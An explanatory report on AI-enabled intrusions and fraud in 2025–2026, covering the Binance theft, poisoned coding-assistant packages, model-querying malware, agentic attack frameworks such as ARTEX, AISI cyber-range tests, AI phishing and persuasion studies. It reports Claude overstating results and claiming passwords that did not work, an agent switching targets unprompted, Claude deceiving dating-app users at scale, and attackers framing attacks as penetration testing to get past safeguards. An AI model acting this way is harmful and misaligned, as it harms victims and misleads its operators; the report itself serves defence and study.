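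On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet engineers' computers. One of those computers held a token for deploying software on Binance's systems. Nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy a malicious script, which reached the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets. They didn't need to steal the wallets' secret keys, because Binance's own system signed the transfers. They moved 233 million units of the currency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes, then took other currencies for almost four hours. Binance says it froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the total.

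The evidence that the AI tool was involved comes from Binance itself, and nobody outside the company has established what the tool did. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) notes that the initial findings don't identify which function the attackers abused. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a "flaw" in the tool, but the Binance statement it quotes mentions only "compromised internal AI tooling". That phrase could mean that the attackers altered the tool, or only that they used it from an employee's account.

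An engineer can't normally take control of colleagues' computers, so the tool may have had wider permissions than he did, in which case the remedy would be to narrow them. Or the attackers may have used the tool to pass something malicious to his colleagues, as MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE did with settings files, which would call for closer control of what employees share through it. Or the tool may only have helped the attackers find information for a more conventional attack. Binance has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which would make sense in any of these cases.

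How much the tool mattered is also debatable. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* summarises an interview with Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore. Segal considers the use of Binance's own AI new, but points out that the fake recruiter, the infected installer, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permissions required no language model. Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security, quoted by ITPro, found it "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to such a large transfer. Binance calls the attack "sophisticated", as breached companies often do, and has promised an independent review.

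An attacker with no AI of their own can still use the victim's. The day after the Binance theft, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported that analysts saw no sign of AI in the attack, but those analysts were discussing whether the attackers had brought their own.

The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking operation, and North Korea denies involvement. The fake job interviews and the interest in programmers' AI tools resemble MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's methods, but that isn't enough to show the same people were responsible.

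### Agents' permissions as a prize

Intruders still look for administrators' passwords, but they now also have reason to look for an AI agent's credentials, settings files and connectors. A connector links the agent to another service, such as a mail system or a document store, often with permission that lasts until somebody withdraws it. A programmer's AI agent with ten connectors may be more useful to an intruder than any one of the programmer's passwords.

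In October 2025 the security company Safety found a fake copy of Claude Code on npm. It contained the real program and three extra files, which intercepted the user's login details, prompts and conversations, according to MyBroadband's *Claude Code trojan found in NPM* (2025). Safety thought the attacker could also run their own commands through the victim's Claude, which would save the attacker money, as other thefts of AI access do. The conversations may be more valuable, since programmers describe their company's code and its weaknesses to an assistant in detail. The package had only 435 downloads when npm removed it.

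In a more serious case a year later, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension, an add-on for programmers' text editors, was available to Cursor users for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that at most 5,000 users were affected. The extension tried to give the attacker a way to log in to each computer later. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the contents, of up to 40 stored values that looked like passwords or keys. The attacker could use that list to decide which computers to enter first.

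In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that groups including TeamPCP, which had poisoned LiteLLM, were also trying to move from compromised AI software into victims' wider networks. There is less evidence that intruders specifically look for connectors. Most known cases involve programmers' tools, perhaps because programmers adopted agents early and their computers already held valuable credentials.

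### Which ordinary controls still work

Narrow permissions limit the damage an intruder can do with an assistant. If the assistant can't search the payment team's documents, an intruder can't use it to get them, however the request is worded. But much of an assistant's value comes from searching across departments. Restricting the assistant also wouldn't have protected the Nx victims' passwords, because the malware could read the same files without it. Protecting them would have required storing them elsewhere or making them expire quickly. Short-lived tokens might have hindered the Binance attackers too, although an intruder who controls an engineer's computer can sometimes obtain a new one.

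Giving an agent its own identity, separate from its owner's, lets investigators see whether a person or an agent opened a file. The company can also disable the agent without locking out the employee. But if that identity has broad permissions, anyone who takes over an employee's account may be able to use them. A safer rule is to allow an action only when both the agent and the person asking have permission for it. That rule doesn't stop an intruder who controls the computer of someone with the right permissions, as the Binance attackers did from 20 October. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's tokens show that administrators can't tell who created an identity from its name, so they have to check each token against a list of those they issued.

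Logs of an agent's actions should include the request, each tool it used and the data it received. These logs belong on a separate server, because malware running as the employee could delete a log on the employee's computer. Segal adds that organisations shouldn't rely on employees to report a break-in, because someone whose computer was infected while they were interviewing for another job may not want to admit it.

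Individual log entries may look innocent, however. A new colleague might also ask how the wallet team releases software, so a reviewer would have to notice that this employee had never needed to know, or that one engineer's assistant had suddenly started dealing with two colleagues' computers. A log of the model's tool calls could also miss MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's backdoor, because the settings file started the download without the model. The company would need ordinary records of which programs ran on the computer, and a rule that a second person must approve changes to shared settings files.

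The most damaging actions need a spending limit or a second person's approval before they happen, because logs can't undo a transfer that takes four minutes. A company also needs a quick way to revoke permissions. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had given themselves authority over some of its Ethereum wallets, outside the withdrawal system's control. Mynavi News reports that Binance needed a special procedure to revoke that authority, and finished at 00:10 UTC on 30 October, about four hours after the first theft.

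## How much of a break-in can AI now carry out by itself?

The Binance thieves ran fake job interviews, stole credentials and used the company's own AI tool. In other recent attacks, the intruders used their own AI agent, which ran commands on the victim's network, read the results and chose the next command, sometimes for hours. An agent's share of the work varies from one stage of a break-in to the next.

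### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide a break-in into stages, although an intruder may repeat some and skip others.

1. Reconnaissance means finding out about a target. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers ask models for the staff structure of large companies' finance and security departments. One tried to learn the exact make and model of a particular person's computer. A person usually still chooses whom to attack.
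2. Preparation means writing or obtaining malware and other tools. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and 560 of them (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. The attacker still has to decide what the malware should do.
3. Initial access means getting a first foothold, through a stolen password, a deceived employee or a software flaw. Agents can try known flaws on many systems, but people often do this part themselves. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky investigated. The attackers broke in by hand through a database server.
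4. Persistence and discovery mean making sure the access lasts and mapping the network. Two weeks after that break-in, the attackers put an AI agent to work. It secured lasting access and examined the first computer within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network.
5. Privilege escalation means gaining an administrator's powers, and lateral movement means going from one computer to others. A few days later, the agent needed less than an hour to move between computers, collect passwords and copy a database.
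6. The last stage is theft or damage, such as copying files or locking them for ransom. An agent can find and copy the data, but people generally decide what it is worth and try to sell it.

Guru and colleagues found much less use of AI in the later stages of a break-in, with only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) having used Claude for lateral movement. An attacker can test malware at home and ask for corrections, but a wrong command on a live network may alert the victim. These figures cover one company's models and end in March 2026, before the most popular attack frameworks appeared.

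Later cases show agents handling those stages quickly. In one, an agent connected to a decoy server that Amazon set up to attract attackers. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that the agent found a tool offering fake cloud credentials in 348 milliseconds and tested them within ten seconds. It took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including five attempts to get data out by different methods. Amazon has only moderate confidence that no person was directing the agent. The decoy offered its credentials to any visitor, so the agent's job was easier than it would be on most real servers.

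### Malware that asks a model for code

The earliest cases used a model for a single task. In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group found PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that requested new code from Gemini while running. Antivirus software often recognises malware by fixed patterns in its code, so a program that keeps rewriting itself might escape detection. One version was meant to request a complete rewrite every hour, though the developer had disabled the rewriting function in another. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device or network.

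In the same month, Google saw a Russian state hacking group, APT28, use a program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program was disguised as an image generator, but it queried Qwen, an open-weight model, for Windows commands that would collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents. It then ran the commands without checking them. Google says this was the first time it had observed malware querying a language model in a live operation. The developer could easily have written such simple commands into the program. As with the Nx malware, the advantage of using a model was probably that a scanner is less likely to flag a request in English.

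Researchers at New York University wrote PromptLock, another early example, as a demonstration, but the security company ESET at first mistook it for active ransomware, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

HONESTCUE, which Google described in February 2026, also prompts Gemini for ways to disguise its code. PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones, gives the model a larger role. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the malware sends Gemini a goal and a list of everything on the phone's screen, with positions. Gemini returns an action and a place on the screen, and the malware performs the tap or swipe, so its author doesn't need to know the layout of every phone. The only known use is to keep PROMPTSPY running by fixing it in the list of recent apps, but the goal is separate text, so an operator could supply a different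 one.

PROMPTSPY prevents its own removal without using AI, by placing an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button so that the button appears not to work.

All these programs depend on a connection to a model and, usually, on a working key. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY, although PROMPTSPY's operators could send it a new key remotely. The agent in Kaspersky's case avoided this weakness because its model ran on the attackers' own server and sent commands to a simple program on the victim's computer. The victim's security software therefore had no unusual AI traffic to find.

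### GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and links to the Chinese state. The group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing tools, and connected those tools to Claude so that it could run them, read the results and decide what to try next. Guru and colleagues write that, in one operation, the agent scouted targets, exploited weaknesses, moved through networks and stole data. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

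People chose the targets and approved the important steps. Anthropic estimated at the time that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with perhaps four to six human decisions in each campaign. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

The percentage is easy to misread because an agent can carry out nearly all the actions in a break-in and still depend on a person for the choices that determine whether the operation is worth doing. Scanning a network takes thousands of small actions, for example, while choosing a foreign ministry as the target takes one decision.

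Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 their maximum risk score of 100. But the group used 30 of the techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack methods. Dozens of accounts with medium scores used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 was unusual because the software around the model let Claude go from one technique to the next without waiting for a person.

### A zero-day and a six-hour campaign

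A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers know about before the software's maker has a fix. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day attack program that it believes criminals developed with AI. The flaw, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, let an attacker who already had a valid password get past two-factor authentication, the second check at login. Several criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once. Google worked with the tool's maker to close the flaw and may have stopped the campaign before it began.

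Google has "high confidence" that AI helped to find the flaw as well as write the program. Some of its evidence is that the program contained long explanatory notes, tidy textbook formatting and an invented severity score, all typical of a language model's code. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the program, but a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code.

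The type of flaw somewhat supports Google's view. The tool's programmers had written an exception that trusted certain logins, which contradicted the rule requiring a second check. Conventional testing software looks mainly for crashes and unsafe handling of data, and this flaw involved neither. A language model can read the code, work out what the programmers intended and notice the contradiction, but an experienced person could too.

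A case from the second quarter of 2026, which Mandiant investigated, was much more automated. After compromising an organisation's cloud servers, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign to steal passwords and keys from other organisations. According to Help Net Security, the campaign took less than six hours and compromised thousands of credentials.

The attacker supplied a prompt and written instructions for the agents. The agents managed the scanning for flaws, fixed problems as they arose and switched between internet addresses to avoid blocks. They worked from the first victim's servers, so their traffic came from a legitimate company. The published account doesn't describe how the attacker got into those servers. The six hours exclude that break-in but include writing the software, which would once have taken a programmer much longer.

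### How an attack framework works

An attacker no longer has to build such a system, because several are available as free software. Most were written for penetration testing, in which an organisation permits someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses, but they also work against organisations that have not given permission.

A framework of this kind gives one or more AI agents tools chosen for breaking into computers. The operator types a goal in ordinary language. A planning agent divides it into tasks and hands them to worker agents. Each worker can run commands and conventional scanning programs, and reads the output as text. It adds what it learns to a shared record of the computers, accounts and flaws found so far. The planner uses this record to set new tasks and to choose what else to try if one route fails.

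The shared record lets an intrusion continue for days. Without it, a model would lose track of early discoveries, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Using the record also takes a lot of computation. In one intrusion, the planning agents of a framework called ARTEX read about 1.4 billion tokens, very roughly a billion words. Presumably much of that was the same record, reread before each decision.

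Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes a similar cycle in another framework, CAIRN, whose agents observe, assess, decide and act. Google has also seen attackers use PentAGI, HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI, which ran the Kaspersky campaign. HexStrike AI connects a model to more than 150 security tools (iTnews, *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*).

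These frameworks don't need a built-in model. ARTEX can connect to Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, Grok and others. If one company closes the operator's account, the operator can enter a key for another company's model and continue with the same record.

### ARTEX and the FBI's warning

A Chinese developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing framework, in July 2026. On 13 November the FBI warned that various attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, governments, defence companies, hospitals and others. Some had gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services.

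Most of the attackers' installations that investigators examined used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI cited the models' low price, their ability, and the lack of observable restrictions when the user describes the work as penetration testing. Refusals by the leading American models may therefore do little to stop this kind of attack.

The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October because of the abuse and said it was only for authorised testing, but other people already had copies. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet in early November. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the count would miss any installation behind a firewall.

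The confirmed campaigns include thefts from South Korean financial companies in late September and early October. The FBI says they affected about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike, which investigated the thefts, thinks the attacker was probably one person in China who wanted money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the attacker used ARTEX to find flaws and get into particular services, including one that brokers used to check the progress of loans. The attacker then asked Claude to help find Telegram groups that might buy the data.

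In a second campaign, attackers compromised a backup service called ConnectWise Cloud Backup. Microsoft attributes the campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attackers accessed more than 2,250 of the customers' cloud accounts, while NDTV Profit reports that they tried to sign in to them. Some attempts may have failed, so that figure is best treated as an upper limit on the number of accounts they entered.

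The largest known campaign began on 17 October. Over 11 days, a Chinese-linked spying group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used a single ARTEX installation against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike said about 140 were compromised (The Vanguard USA, *CrowdStrike*, 2026), including some where it was only moderately confident that the break-in had succeeded. It confirmed that the attackers did further work inside nine organisations.

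Transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered show how the group divided the work between its operator and its AI agents. The operator told the agents to extract administrators' passwords and find Windows computers without CrowdStrike's security software. Against a Greek government body, the operator supplied a file from 2022 containing the mail server's authentication keys, which somebody had stolen years earlier. The agent quickly used the keys to forge an administrator's credentials and read mailboxes, where it found settings for entering the internal network.

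CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person working by hand might send up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could send more than 1,500. This speed lets one operator keep many break-ins going at once, though it doesn't make an agent nearly 40 times as effective, because many of the commands would be routine or useless.

Amazon found another use of ARTEX in a campaign that ran from 3 October to 5 November. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents stole keys from AI applications exposed on the internet, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. They then used the pooled keys to access the models they needed to find more keys. Operators had told the agents which countries to search and in what order, and to prefer companies' live systems to personal projects.

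The agents then exposed the campaign by sending requests containing records of their own work to Amazon's decoys, which looked like AI services. Several other discoveries also depended on carelessness. For example, CrowdStrike found the South Korean attacker's session histories in folders that anyone could read. Published cases may therefore overrepresent careless attackers and be weaker evidence of what a careful one can do with the same software.

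### Where people still take over

An agent can fail at one stage and leave a person to finish the attack. Unit 42 followed a Chinese-speaking attacker who directed a DeepSeek agent through Telegram. The agent looked up possible targets, found tools for attacking them and started attacks without further approval.

Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes one attempt from start to finish. An AI agent attacked a tool for building AI applications, but the target's settings blocked the attack. Without being told to, the agent searched for more valuable targets, chose a different program and obtained attack code for it, but could not get past a login. The attacker then switched to conventional methods against other systems, and Unit 42 attributes the confirmed break-ins to that manual work.

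An agent that changes its target after a failure is more flexible than an ordinary scanner. But this agent had no victim, even though a log of its activity would have shown many stages carried out "autonomously". Reports of autonomous attacks should include whether the automated part succeeded.

Errors are also common in successful attacks. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes an intruder who found cloud keys in a publicly readable storage folder and gained full control of the victim's cloud account in under ten minutes, using code that showed signs of having been written by a language model. The intruder also tried account numbers that didn't exist, some with digits in ascending order. Such mistakes delay software less than they would a person, because software can try the next number immediately.

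### exploit_agent and the word "autonomous"

In November 2026, Google reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time", as quoted by Help Net Security. The evidence came from a server its operator had left exposed. The server held a framework called exploit_agent, connected to several models.

When a software maker publishes a security update, the changed lines of code show roughly where the flaw was. Attackers have long studied updates to work out how to break into computers whose owners haven't installed them yet. exploit_agent did this continuously for popular web applications. It compared the code before and after an update, looked for the flaw, wrote an attack and ran it.

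The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server. One script removed rival attackers' webshells. A note in Russian labelled the keys for the models as belonging to an exploit_agent "pilot". The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

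Two months earlier, in a September report that seems to conflict with this, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets, according to Help Net Security. In early November, after the Vapor Panda campaign, Rohit Nambiar of Google Threat Intelligence Group still saw no evidence of fully autonomous hacking, according to iTnews.

The statements are easier to reconcile if a "fully autonomous pipeline" means a whole operation. Google's September report also included the six-hour campaign, in which agents managed the scanning "autonomously", so Google evidently didn't think automating one part was enough to qualify. The November finding covers more of an operation, from a published update to a running attack. That work previously required a person with some skill, and automating it is a real change.

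But somebody still had to build exploit_agent, supply its keys and decide which applications it should watch. The published accounts don't establish whether exploit_agent stole the data on the server or what share of its attacks worked. The operator may have run the password-guessing and webshell scripts by hand. Kumari's headline calls the operation the "first autonomous AI cyberattack", which is misleading because only one part of it fits that description.

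### Familiar methods at higher speed

Google says that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same". Attackers with agents still use stolen passwords and unrepaired flaws. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Meyers similarly says that the main danger is the greater speed and scale of existing methods, and that organisations that monitor their systems around the clock can still detect them.

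Some of the speed also predates capable agents. In December 2025, two Chinese-linked groups exploited a serious flaw in web software within 24 hours of its disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's view that fast exploitation was already common before attackers used the leading models to search for flaws. So an attack a day after an update is weak evidence that AI was involved.

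Agents are also conspicuous. Google says the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code. It recorded one ARTEX sequence that produced 27 events in 23 seconds, which no person could do by hand. A company can watch for this, but if an intruder can reach an administrator's account within three hours, responding to an alert the next morning will probably be too late. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as they improve.

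Many attack programs written by AI don't work. After the release on 21 October of fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, people published hundreds of supposed attack programs that didn't work, and security teams still had to check each one. Some of these may have come from people seeking attention, and attackers who test their code privately probably fail less often. An agent that can run its own code and read the errors has an advantage over someone who copies a chatbot's first answer.

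Without AI, most of these break-ins would still be possible, but a small group couldn't attempt 200 of them in 11 days. Automated scanners have tried known flaws on millions of computers for decades, but a scanner stops when it has tried every flaw on its list. An AI agent can also combine a password from one system with a flaw in another, which used to require a person for each victim.

### What the simulated networks measured

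Investigators of real attacks rarely know how often an agent failed or how much help it had. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures both with cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended range called The Last Ones. It then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

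AISI's Zero Energy cyber range simulates a company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate Windows networks, for office work, administration and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and security software on the computers. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in. A model starts with network access but no login, and must obtain the stored, scrambled form of the research network's main administrator password.

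AISI published its results on 1 December. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and Help Net Security gives the typical times.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

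Given only the goal, the models formed ideas about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test those ideas, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. This behaviour makes the result more impressive than an agent succeeding by working through a list of known flaws, which is mostly what the real campaigns of 2026 involved.

The consistency is also striking, but all 23 successes were on one network, Zero Energy. They show that these models can reliably solve it, but give much less evidence about how often they would succeed on a different network.

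An error in the range's router also made the task easier. It let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Zero Energy therefore tested the later stages of an intrusion and largely left out initial access. AISI plans to test starts from both outside and inside the network in the next version. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation.

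Zero Energy had automatic security software, but the most important thing it lacked was a security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and respond. On a real network, a defender who noticed the intrusion in its second hour could disconnect a computer or cancel a password, and the model would have to start again with the victim on guard. On a range without defenders, a model also loses little when an attempt fails, however conspicuous the attempt was. The results can't show whether the model could avoid detection if it had to, or whether it could finish the attack before anyone reacted.

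In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also says the tests don't prove AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks.

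AISI ran the models with their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. For now, an attacker would have to get past those safeguards or use a weaker model. The National Cyber Security Centre estimates that open models are four to six months behind the leading ones, a shorter lag than Rescorla's estimate of six months to a year. ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* reports that, on the Centre's estimate, attackers could have open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, and could run them without any provider's safeguards or monitoring.

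## What does AI add to fraud and impersonation?

A fraudster doesn't have to break into a computer if they can persuade an employee to hand over a password or make a payment. In business email compromise, for example, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks for payment to a new account. This fraud requires no AI, and it causes the highest median losses, according to FBI figures cited in *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026).

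AI makes impersonation more convincing and lets one criminal keep it up with many people at once. It also removes some familiar warning signs, such as clumsy language. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing emails, found that they have fewer obvious spelling and grammar errors and often combine more methods of persuasion than emails written by people.

### Familiar faces on a video call

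A deepfake is a recording or live feed in which AI imitates a person's face or voice. Voice-cloning software uses recordings of someone to produce new speech that sounds like them. On a live call, it can convert the attacker's speech into the copied voice, while another program replaces the attacker's face with the copied one in each video frame. Executives are easy to copy because their companies publish their talks and interviews.

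The best-known payment fraud using AI impersonation cost the engineering company Arup about $25.6 million. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's finance chief in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but made 15 transfers after joining a video call with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake. They believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from existing recordings and added cloned voices, so the call may have involved little real conversation.

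The employee was right to doubt the message, but the video call removed that doubt. Until recently, seeing several colleagues on a screen was a sensible check. One large loss shows that this kind of fraud can work, but not how often it does.

### Phishing emails written for one person

Phishing experiments measure success rates, but for a much smaller step than making a payment. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, wrote a profile and used it to write an email. They tested it on 101 people recruited around universities, who expected targeted marketing emails but didn't know they would receive imitation phishing.

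The fully automated emails persuaded 54% of recipients to click a link, the same share as an email written by human experts. An ordinary spam email persuaded 12%. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same figures.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind either 54% result could plausibly be between 35% and 73%. The comparison was also uneven because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the tool wrote a separate email for each person, using details such as projects and colleagues. The experiment therefore shows that AI can research individuals and write to them, but not that it writes as well as an expert who has the same information.

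*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with about 7,700 employees of a German university. Given only an email address, the study's software searched the web, used open-weight models to turn the first five results into a profile, chose a plausible sender and wrote the email. A researcher wrote to 100 other employees using the same kind of information, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write.

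| Type of email | Clicks, Heiding and colleagues | Clicks, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 4.1% (human-written), 3.7% (AI-written) |
| Tailored by a person | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI, with human help | 56% | – |

With the same information, the researcher's emails did more than twice as well as the AI's. But each one took the researcher seven minutes, while each AI email cost about $0.03, which changes who is worth emailing.

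Czybik and colleagues say that AI tailoring almost tripled the click rate, but part of that difference arose because employees with no public information online, who rarely clicked, could receive only generic emails. Among employees who did have public information online, generic emails had click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the email and the group. These results suggest that tailoring came closer to doubling the click rate than tripling it, though each group had only about 100 people.

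Other differences between the two experiments help to explain why the rates in the first are so much higher. Heiding and colleagues' recruits had signed up to receive emails, while the German university had warned its staff about phishing a week earlier and told them to delete anything suspicious. But the university let the emails through its spam filter, which a criminal can't arrange.

Employees with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on the AI's tailored emails; about 6% did. They may have been more wary, or the models may have made poor use of longer profiles. Another possible reason is that personal details can expose a fraud. Francia and colleagues asked 180 American workers to rate emails that GPT-4o had written using increasing amounts of information, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague's name and a shared project. Each additional level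 raised the average rating by only 2.4 points out of 100, and the odds of someone saying they'd click by 28%. Details that matched a person's routine made an email more believable. Wrong or vague details raised suspicion, as did requests that would normally arrive some other way.

When emails were more personalized, workers who said they wouldn't click chose to report them less often and delete them more often. If people behave the same way at work, security teams may hear less about the most carefully tailored attacks. But the participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do with a full inbox.

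All three experiments ended with a click or a stated intention to click. In a real fraud, the victim usually then has to enter a password or open a file. The attacker has to get past any second login check and find something worth stealing, and a payment has to go through before anyone stops it. A method that doubles clicks might therefore far less than double losses, or hardly increase them at all if a company's later checks are good.

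Defenders can use the same models to screen incoming mail. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate emails tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%, which would make a filter unusable.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

Many frauds depend on a long conversation, in which the criminal can answer objections and build trust. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It covers four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement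 again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

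The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

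A bot impersonating a person would have to write shorter, slower replies, because instant 300-word replies are likely to arouse suspicion. It would then lose most of its measured advantage in persuasion, but would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater. A criminal can run thousands of such bots, far more than the number of champion debaters they could ever hire.

However, these experiments were very different from pension fraud. The participants were paid volunteers who gave pennies they had just received to a charity they had probably heard of. Someone asked to transfer their savings has more reason to be careful, and can take a day to ask a relative. The AI's effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading would matter to a political campaign, but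 it matters less to a fraudster, who only needs the victim to stay persuaded until the money has gone.

### Dating apps full of invented people

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who talked with at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages. Users had a limited number of messages and paid for more.

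The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companionship or role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed how the business worked. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where users mentioned serious illness or distress.

The studio could automate affectionate conversation, but it still paid people to appear on video. It instructed Claude to avoid requests for video calls and used other software to track which users were becoming suspicious. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to hired workers, who took live video calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the app was genuine.

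The case is good evidence that AI can keep up a deception on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence of how profitable that is, because Anthropic does not report how much users spent in total.

### Accounts with an invented past

Influence campaigns, which try to shift public opinion covertly, also need accounts that look like real people's. A social media company can easily spot thousands of new accounts that start posting the same political message on their first day. In November 2026, Google described a contractor that was building a platform to avoid such detection. Help Net Security reports that the platform was meant to run more than 100,000 accounts through remotely controlled phones. A language model would make each new account scroll and browse like an ordinary user for a while before it posted any campaign messages. The contractor planned to sell the platform to its own government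 and to foreign clients.

Google had investigated another platform in August, aimed at regional politics in Europe and the Middle East. The platform prompted models to copy local slang and add typing errors, and it made generated images look like phone photographs, with grain and uneven light. The errors may make a message more convincing to readers who have learned to distrust polished text.

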